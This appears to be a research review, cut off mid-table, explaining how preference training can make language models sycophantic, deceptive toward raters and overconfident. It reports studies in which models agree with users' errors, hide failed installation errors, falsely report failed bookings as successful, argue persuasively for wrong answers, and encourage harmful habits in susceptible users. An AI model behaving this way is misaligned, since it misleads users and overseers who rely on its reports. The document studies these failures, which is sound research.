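A chatbot may learn to give in to mistaken users from raters who prefer agreeable answers, or from ordinary text during pretraining. The first large study of sycophancy, by Perez and colleagues in 2022, gave some support to both views. Each prompt described a user and their views on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked a question to which those views suggested an answer. Larger models sided with the user more often. But Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that large pretrained models already sided with the user before RLHF, which neither increased nor reduced the tendency.

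Results differed on other models. Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger pretrained PaLM models, and instruction tuning increased it. The blogger nostalgebraist reran part of the Perez test on OpenAI's models and found little or no sycophancy in the pretrained versions. Only later instruction-tuned versions showed a clear tendency to agree with users.

### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on factual questions. A user's wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27 per cent. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when users asked whether it was sure. Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so these results alone could not show how much the feedback contributed.

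The researchers examined 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that raters preferred a response. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful responses.

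Strong optimisation can greatly amplify a six-point preference for agreement, which the Bradley–Terry model converts into a reward bonus of about 0.24. If agreement earned that bonus and nothing else differed, training would multiply the odds of agreement by 1.3 at an optimisation strength of β = 1 and by 11 at β = 10. When the user is wrong, however, an agreeing answer also loses any reward raters give for truth, so the bonus alone does not determine whether training increases or decreases agreement.

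Later evidence suggests that the human bias toward agreement is inconsistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human comparisons and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often appeared where agreement was appropriate.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. When a user stated a misconception, the model scored a persuasive endorsement of it above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The test was severe because each endorsement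 was the one that another reward model had rated best out of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, also chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 sampled answers (best-of-N) made answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong belief or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 repeated misattributions more often and tailored its feedback more to whether the user liked an argument. Best-of-N gave less sycophantic answers when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the text that the reward model scored, so the original reward had left more sycophancy than necessary.

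### The comparisons that set the direction

Raters can reward agreement on one prompt and correction on another. Shapira and colleagues show that whether feedback favors agreement or correction on a given prompt depends on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Comparing two agreeing answers shows which one raters prefer, but not whether they prefer agreement to correction.

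Let y1 be an agreeing answer and y0 a correcting one, each drawn from the base policy's answers of that kind. The mixed-pair bias is the average log-odds that raters choose agreement:

B(x) = E[log(P(y1 preferred to y0) / P(y0 preferred to y1))]

If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and labels are unlimited, the fitted reward difference r(x,y1) − r(x,y0) equals the log-odds for every pair. Averaging both sides gives

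average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers = B(x)

Light training therefore makes the model more sycophantic on that prompt if B is positive and less so if B is negative.

B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90 per cent of the agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, while the other 10 per cent are absurd and lose 99 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of mixed pairs. But the log-odds of winning are +0.41 for the plausible answers and −4.60 for the absurd ones, so B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, and light training reduces agreement.

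The reduction in agreement comes from removing absurd answers. Above β ≈ 0.1, plausible agreement grows enough to outweigh this, and at β = 1 the odds of agreement are 1.35 times what they were before training.

Real reward models match raters only approximately. Suppose the model's predicted choice probabilities on mixed pairs are off by ε on average, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap is then at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, agreement is guaranteed to score higher on average if B is above 0.22, the log-odds of a 55.5 per cent preference. If the raters' bias is milder than that, an average error of two percentage points can leave it unclear whether agreement scores higher. They also construct a case with partly circular preferences in which B is +0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07.

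If raters favour answers that agree with whoever is asking, B can be positive for users with opposite views, even when the raters take no side on the issue. Balancing the opinions in the prompts would not remove that bias.

### How often rewards tilt towards agreement

Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in existing reward models. Each prompt combined a factual question with a simulated user's guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

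Corrective answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 per cent, with similar figures for all three reward models. Tone may explain part of the difference in scores, because the two sets of instructions probably produced different styles and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. At least one prompt contained no false belief to correct, since the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and guesses blue.

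The next test split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the rest. A pattern like this was likely, since the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the answers. But the tilt was measured on one model's scripted answers and still predicted how sycophancy changed in another model's ordinary answers, which is more informative. An existing PPO-trained version of the second model was also more sycophantic than the version before PPO.

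### A penalty on agreement

A developer could try to subtract the undeserved bonus. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward by λ whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Let m1 and m0 again be the averages of exp(βr), here among agreeing and correcting answers. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by m1/m0, and the penalty multiplies them by a further exp(−βλ). The two effects cancel when

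λ = (1/β)·log(m1/m0)

If m1 is no larger than m0, λ is zero. In the example with absurd answers, λ at β = 1 is log 1.35, or 0.30.

The resulting policy has the lowest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would produce, among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the base policy. It keeps what training learned about which corrections are better than others, and changes only how often the model corrects users rather than agreeing with them.

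The paper proves this but does not train a model with the penalty. It cites work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a similar signal and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The penalty would require a detector that recognises false beliefs and endorsements of them, even when the user only implies the belief. The policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Even a perfect detector would only prevent an increase in endorsements, so a model that endorsed half of all false beliefs before preference training would still endorse half of them afterwards.

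### Users who judge answers to their own questions

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that shared mistaken beliefs bias feedback more when people label answers to their own prompts, as chatbot users always do when they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users may also like conversations that serve them badly. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found that users at first gave positive ratings to conversations where the chatbot had undermined their decision-making.

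The best-known case of sycophancy involved this kind of feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced a reply that called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius".

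OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. This update combined a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main signal and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift.

Even a useful signal, such as user ratings, could train a model to agree with users. Suppose the main reward scores agreeing answers 0.5 points lower than corrections on average, while user ratings score them 1 point higher. The combined reward is higher for agreeing answers once user ratings carry more than a third of the total weight.

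OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and the company released the model because the user results were positive. The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so much of it measured the same kind of approval that the update had trained on. This made it poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased people too much.

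By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, which Willison quotes, the company had already said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode is consistent with the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts, but OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

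### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates how common sycophancy is in ordinary use. Among a million conversations from March and April 2026, the company identified about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. A Claude model acting as an automated grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them. The rate was 25 per cent for relationships and 38 per cent for spirituality. It was 18 per cent when users pushed back, compared with 9 per cent when they did not.

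Anthropic then wrote synthetic relationship conversations based on the ways users push back. Claude produced two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. To test the resulting models, Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Much else changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement.

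Another approach is to split the reward into parts. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, argue that a single score hides the difference between giving in to pressure and ignoring evidence. They rewarded models for keeping the answer they gave without pressure, following the supplied evidence, and changing position when the evidence changed. They also penalised vague agreement and rewarded correctness on factual questions. A separate model calculated these rewards by judging whether one text implied or contradicted another, so the method needed no human ratings.

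After training, five models adopted a user's wrong answer about 16 percentage points less often on a test with forms of pressure that the training had not included. This was a large improvement, but they still did so 53 to 64 per cent of the time, down from 69 to 80 per cent. They also became less likely to offer emotional validation or to avoid giving direct advice. They did not get better at challenging a user's framing or at judging the morality of the user's conduct. Removing one part of the reward mostly worsened the behaviour that part targeted, but this was measured with the same text-comparison model that the reward used.

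### Agreement before preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that preference training plays only a secondary part in sycophancy. They tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. The table gives the models' sycophancy scores as percentages. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, the Perez test measures agreement with users' opinions, and ELEPHANT measures validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

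| Test | Model | Pretrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
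| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the Perez test, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

These results undermine the claim that preference training creates most sycophancy, at least in small open models. They are weaker evidence about human raters, because language models supplied or judged most of the preference pairs for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues also note that much of the fine-tuning data came from frontier models that had themselves been preference-trained, and those models may have passed on habits they learned from it. Sycophancy that exists before preference training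 also doesn't rule out amplification, since training can only amplify a tendency to agree that is already there.

Part of the dispute comes from how researchers measure sycophancy. A model changes its answer only if the user's influence exceeds its initial confidence, and Yao and colleagues measured the two separately, in log-odds. For example, if the user's claim shifts the log-odds by 2 towards the user's answer, the model changes its answer if it initially favoured its own by 1, but not if it favoured it by 3. Later training usually makes models more confident, so a trained model may change its answers less often while giving the user's claim as much weight as before.

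Across 13 versions of models from five families, every pretrained model already deferred to claims placed in the question, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Backing down after a user's objection, however, was largely absent from pretrained models and present in every version with further training, including those with supervised fine-tuning alone.

That second finding appears to conflict with the high SycEval scores of pretrained models in the table, but the tests differed. Yao and colleagues followed a multiple-choice answer with a bare objection, while SycEval used open-ended answers and increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with citations.

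The clearest evidence that preference labels can matter comes from OLMo 3, which abandoned 12 per cent of its correct answers before DPO and 32 per cent after. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces most of this increase to pairs in which a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote every preferred answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected answer. The larger Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. DPO on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent. When the researchers reversed the labels but kept the same prompts and answers, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

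The full preference dataset contained no obvious examples of a model giving in to a false objection. Users corrected a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 examples, and none of those showed sycophantic agreement. OLMo 3 seems to have learned a broad difference between the two Qwen models, which then affected how it handled objections. The mixed-pair condition would not have predicted this, because it applies to each prompt separately. The labels were based on model size rather than anyone's judgement, so the experiment shows how strongly preference labels can change sycophancy but not whether human labels usually increase or reduce it.

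## Does training on approval teach models to mislead the people who judge them?

An AI agent that searches the web, edits files or reads a long document does much of its work out of the rater's view, and a rater who sees only the result has to guess the rest. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out which behavior training rewards in that situation.

### Good work and work that looks good

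A run is everything an agent does on a task, and u(s) is the true utility of run s. The rater sees only part of the run, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which runs could have produced it. The apparent utility, v(s), is the average of u over those possible runs, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with v in place of u, and a given run always produces the same log, then with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns v rather than u.

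Let E⁺ be the average of max(0, v − u) over a policy's runs, which measures how much raters overestimate it. Let E⁻ be the average of max(0, u − v), which measures how much they underestimate it. Then

average v = average u + E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the best policy, meaning the one with the highest average true utility. A policy shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate its utility more than they would the best policy's, and it also looks better to them. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate its utility less than they would the best policy's, but its true utility is lower. In overjustification, the agent gives up too much utility to prove its worth to raters.

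Their theorem compares a policy that looks best but is not truly best with one that is truly best but does not look best. The first must show at least one of the two failures. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises average v and lowers average u, so by the equation above, E⁺ − E⁻ must rise. This requires E⁺ to rise, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ to fall, which is overjustification.

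In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on its chips. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. Attempts to install CUDA succeed half the time. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the error message loses 1 more. If the log does not mention CUDA, the rater thinks the agent is as likely to have never tried as to have failed and hidden the error.

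| Agent's choice after installing the driver | True utility | Apparent utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA, log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

A hidden failure is worth −5, but the rater sees an even chance of 1 or −5 and so values it at −2 on average. A logged failure is worth −4, and the rater values it at −4. Because −2 is higher than −4, training favours hiding errors, even though raters dislike hidden errors and suspect there may be one.

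Training stops favouring hiding only if the rater is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals a failure. But more suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten, and the rater is 90 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping after the driver is the best choice, worth 1 point, but the rater values it at −4.4. The rater correctly values an openly logged attempt to install CUDA at −2.5. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the log shows that the agent hid nothing.

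### When modelling the rater's view helps

A developer who knew what raters saw and believed could use their comparisons to work out the average of the reward u over each belief, up to a shared constant, and then look for a reward that produces those averages. Lang and colleagues prove that this recovers u unless some other reward would give the same averages. They call the remaining freedom the ambiguity.

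The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log and is worth 11 points whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, a reward model that gives 21 points to one and 1 to the other fits every comparison just as well. A policy trained on that reward might still hide errors, and more comparisons would not help.

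In the paper's other main example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. NumPy installs silently unless the agent asks for a long log. Ordinary training led the agent to skip NumPy when raters were trusting and to produce an unwanted long log when they were suspicious. The comparisons in this example leave no ambiguity, and training that modelled the raters' beliefs found the best policy in both cases. Across both examples, it succeeded in three of four tests, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that, without ambiguity, small mistakes about the raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered utility.

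Applying this to a chatbot would require a model of what real raters believe about work they have not seen, and those beliefs differ from person to person. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the theory of such models and proposes a way to use them in practice.

### An experiment with human judges

The theorem shows what behavior training rewards, but not whether a language model will learn that behavior. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks where they could check whether answers were correct.

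The first task was reading comprehension. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens and two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second was programming, where a solution counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on examples for each task, then trained it further with PPO.

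The experiments used three rewards. For reading comprehension, one reward model was task-specific and trained on people's earlier judgements of answers and arguments, while the other was general and trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that raters usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

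New raters then judged outputs from before and after PPO on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced each output. For reading comprehension, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes per question. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
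|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The bottom row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it does not reflect a change in which questions the model could answer.

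Raters worked as hard after the models were trained as before. They used their full three minutes on the passages both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs. Depending on the setting, 71 to 90 per cent of raters made more errors after training. Their comments suggest that the trained reading model contradicted itself less and invented more plausible evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the raters' own tests despite being wrong.

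As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less, which suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the larger rise in the other models.

### Faults in the set-up

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code. They posted their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in December 2025, and it appeared in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference.

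During PPO, the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 per cent of the questions as unanswerable from what remained. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, not the story. They could not check an answer against the text, so a convincing argument for a wrong answer could score as well as one for the right answer. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

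The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the length limit may have encouraged dense code, which people find harder to check.

They reran one of the three settings, reading comprehension with the general reward. With the original set-up, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, roughly matching the original result. They then switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model argue before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as reward increased.

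A further run kept the new model and answer format but went back to the shortened stories and a reward model that had no access to the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the gain. But accuracy did not fall as it had in the original set-up, so missing text alone cannot explain that decline. The critique's summary nevertheless attributes the decline entirely to the missing text.

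The critics counted a run as reward hacking only if reward rose while accuracy fell, but Wen and colleagues had reported that approval rose while accuracy hardly changed. A run with flat accuracy could still have made wrong answers more persuasive. The rerun did not include the human raters needed to test this.

The critics agree that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training. They did not rerun the task-specific or programming settings, partly because each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days. They wrote in the first version they posted that they would be somewhat surprised if cut-off text explained most of the programming result.

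The original researchers replied that both choices were realistic. They wrote that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still do this. They had left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate people who lack time to check a long text. They stood by their description of the effect as unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended. The critics answer that the paper never mentioned these choices and presented its set-up as standard practice.

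### What survives the critique

The critique does not change the finding that raters who had the full passage accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. But the reading results now describe a narrower situation, in which neither the model nor its reward model had the facts needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, so training could improve almost nothing except persuasiveness. This is an extreme case of the partial view that Lang and colleagues analysed. It is weak evidence about training in which raters can check the text and the model can read it.

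The programming result is stronger. The model saw most of the problems in full, and the reward depended on whether the code worked, though only two easy tests checked this. The rate at which raters accepted wrong programs still rose by 18 points. The experiment needs to be rerun with longer limits, and its reward came from a program that imitated human checking rather than from human labels.

A separate experiment without these faults found a similar pattern. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) built a simulated shop in which a chatbot could see each product's features but the customer could not. A 70-billion-parameter language model played the customers and supplied the feedback for training. During training on immediate ratings, the customers' satisfaction rose but their true utility fell.

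The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who each had to find a product that met a requirement. People rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 on average. After they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the average fell to 2.65, and 64 per cent regretted their decision. Their average utility was −0.16, lower than the 0 they would have scored by buying nothing.

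A second chatbot learned from ratings that the simulated customer gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. People rated it 3.69 at first and 3.71 after learning the outcome, and only 23 per cent had regrets. The two chatbots received almost the same first ratings, which are the kind a thumbs-up button collects. The method works because an exaggerated description can change what a customer expects from a product but not what the product does. It requires outcomes that a simulator can predict.

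### Lost knowledge or lost honesty

A model may make false claims after training because it can no longer tell what is true or because it no longer reports it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested these explanations in the same simulated shop. When Llama-3-8B had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature 20.9 per cent of the time before training and 84.5 per cent afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent.

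The researchers estimated the model's beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it gave each answer. Training changed these estimates much less than it changed the model's claims. The researchers measured this gap with an index, 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is the correlation between the model's estimated belief in a statement and whether it asserts the statement. The index is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training, which suggests that the model still represented the facts but that its statements to customers depended on them less. However, multiple-choice probabilities are only an indirect measure of belief, and the feedback again came from a language model.

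### Singling out susceptible users

Training a chatbot on feedback from its own users adds another risk, because the conversation can reveal who will rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with a version of Llama-3-8B that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios.

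Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, a booking failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to report that it had succeeded, much as the theory of partial views predicts. In another, users talked about harmful habits, and the chatbot learned to encourage users who rated encouragement highly. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

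The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in the second scenario susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It identified them from background information, even when that information did not describe them as gullible.

Being outnumbered does not protect susceptible users if the chatbot can tell who they are. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful reply gets a reward of +1 from them and −1 from everyone else, while an appropriate reply gets 0. If the chatbot cannot tell users apart, a harmful reply gets −0.96 on average, so training discourages it. If the prompt identifies the user, training affects replies to each group separately. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1, it multiplies the odds of a harmful reply by 2.7 for susceptible users and by 0.37 for the rest.

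Average scores can also fail to reveal damage that affects few users. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from those of the original model. Even if every susceptible user received a harmful reply, a developer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing no harmful replies.

Two countermeasures had mixed results. Adding general safety data, up to three-quarters of the training mix, did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores, which could falsely reassure developers. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking scenario the trained model replaced its false reports with subtler manipulation.

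Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and they acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. Their results show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a susceptible minority, but not how large that minority is among real users or how often commercial training has this effect. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback links user ratings to greater flattery, but not to the targeting of particular people.

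This risk is lower with paid annotators. The model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general, such as exploiting what they cannot see or lack the time to check. Williams and colleagues point out one exception. When annotators hold the conversations themselves and then rate the replies, their messages can reveal something about them, and the model can then adapt to them as it would to a user.

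## Why can a model become overconfident after preference training?

People who cannot check an answer often judge it by how sure it sounds. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that people tend to act on a wrong answer if it sounds confident and to double-check a right one if it sounds hesitant. A model that sounds surer after training can therefore mislead its users more, even if its answers are no worse.

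A model's confidence takes two main forms. Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to an answer, such as option B in a multiple-choice test. Stated confidence is the confidence the model expresses in writing, such as "I am 80 per cent sure". One can be well calibrated while the other is not, and most users see only the stated confidence. Preference training changes answer probabilities directly. It also changes stated confidence if raters prefer confident wording or reward models score it higher.

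### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90 per cent confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60 per cent confidence, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 15 points and 0, so

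ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, if the same model reported its overall accuracy, 69 per cent, as its confidence in every answer, its ECE would be 0. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

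### How reward sharpens probabilities

Suppose a base policy answers a set of two-choice questions. On each one it gives the more likely answer a probability of 70 per cent, and that answer is right 70 per cent of the time. If the reward is one unit higher for the more likely answer and β = 2, training multiplies that answer's odds by e², from 2.33 to 17.2, which raises its probability to 94.5 per cent. The same answer remains the more likely one on every question, so its accuracy stays at 70 per cent, but ECE rises from 0 to 0.245.

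This can happen even when the reward is accurate. Suppose the reward model cannot tell which answer is right on a particular question, and scores each answer by its chance of being right, 0.7 or 0.3. At β = 5 the gap of 0.4 produces exactly the same shift. Someone who draws one answer per question from the base policy gets a right answer 58 per cent of the time, because the policy often gives its second choice. After training the figure is 68 per cent. The feedback has improved the answers, but the probability now describes how often the model gives an answer rather than how likely that answer is to be right. (The same concentration makes outputs less varied.)

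Pretraining tends to produce a calibrated model, and training for reward then disturbs that calibration. The pretraining loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. A model that gave 70 per cent to answers that were right 60 per cent of the time could reduce this loss by lowering their probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. Each adjustment multiplies the probability of the model's most likely answer by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. They conjecture that models learn such adjustments during pretraining wherever they are easy to learn.

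Preference training applies the same operation for a different purpose. If an answer is correct 70 per cent of the time, raising the model's probability for it from 70 to 94.5 per cent increases the average log loss by 0.30. The preference objective contains only the reward and the KL penalty, not this loss.

### Before and after training

OpenAI published the best-known measurement of this effect in 2023. It tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before and after post-training. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.007 to 0.074. Post-training included more than human feedback, so the figures do not show how much of the rise the feedback caused.

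Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers to each trivia or mathematics question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many of the post-trained models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, while a version trained further with DPO was much worse calibrated.

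Step-by-step reasoning can also disturb calibration. Base models that reasoned this way before answering mathematics questions were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a modest share of the 50 sampled answers. This is consistent with the theory, under which models should be calibrated only when they can predict the spread of their own answers before they start writing.

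Calibration figures for the strongest current models are scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine developers' reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested smaller open models in *Know When You're Wrong* and measured average ECEs between 0.11 and 0.26 over seven tasks for versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4. They did not test the matching base models, so their results don't show which stage of training caused the poor calibration.

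### Raters and reward models that prefer confidence

A model's stated confidence can also rise simply because people reward it. Hosking and colleagues found in 2023 that crowd workers were less likely to notice factual errors in answers written in an assertive style. A reward model trained on such judgements would learn to score an assertive tone highly.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour stated confidence. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, in which one answer is marked as preferred and the other as rejected, and added a high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score out of 10 to each answer. In two of the tests, the answers being compared were identical except for this score. The reward models consistently rated the more confident version higher, whether the answer was a preferred or a rejected one. When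 the rejected answer had the high score and the preferred answer the low one, the models rated the rejected answer higher much more often than they had without the scores.

Leng and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B with PPO. In some runs, they added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without reasoning first.

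| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
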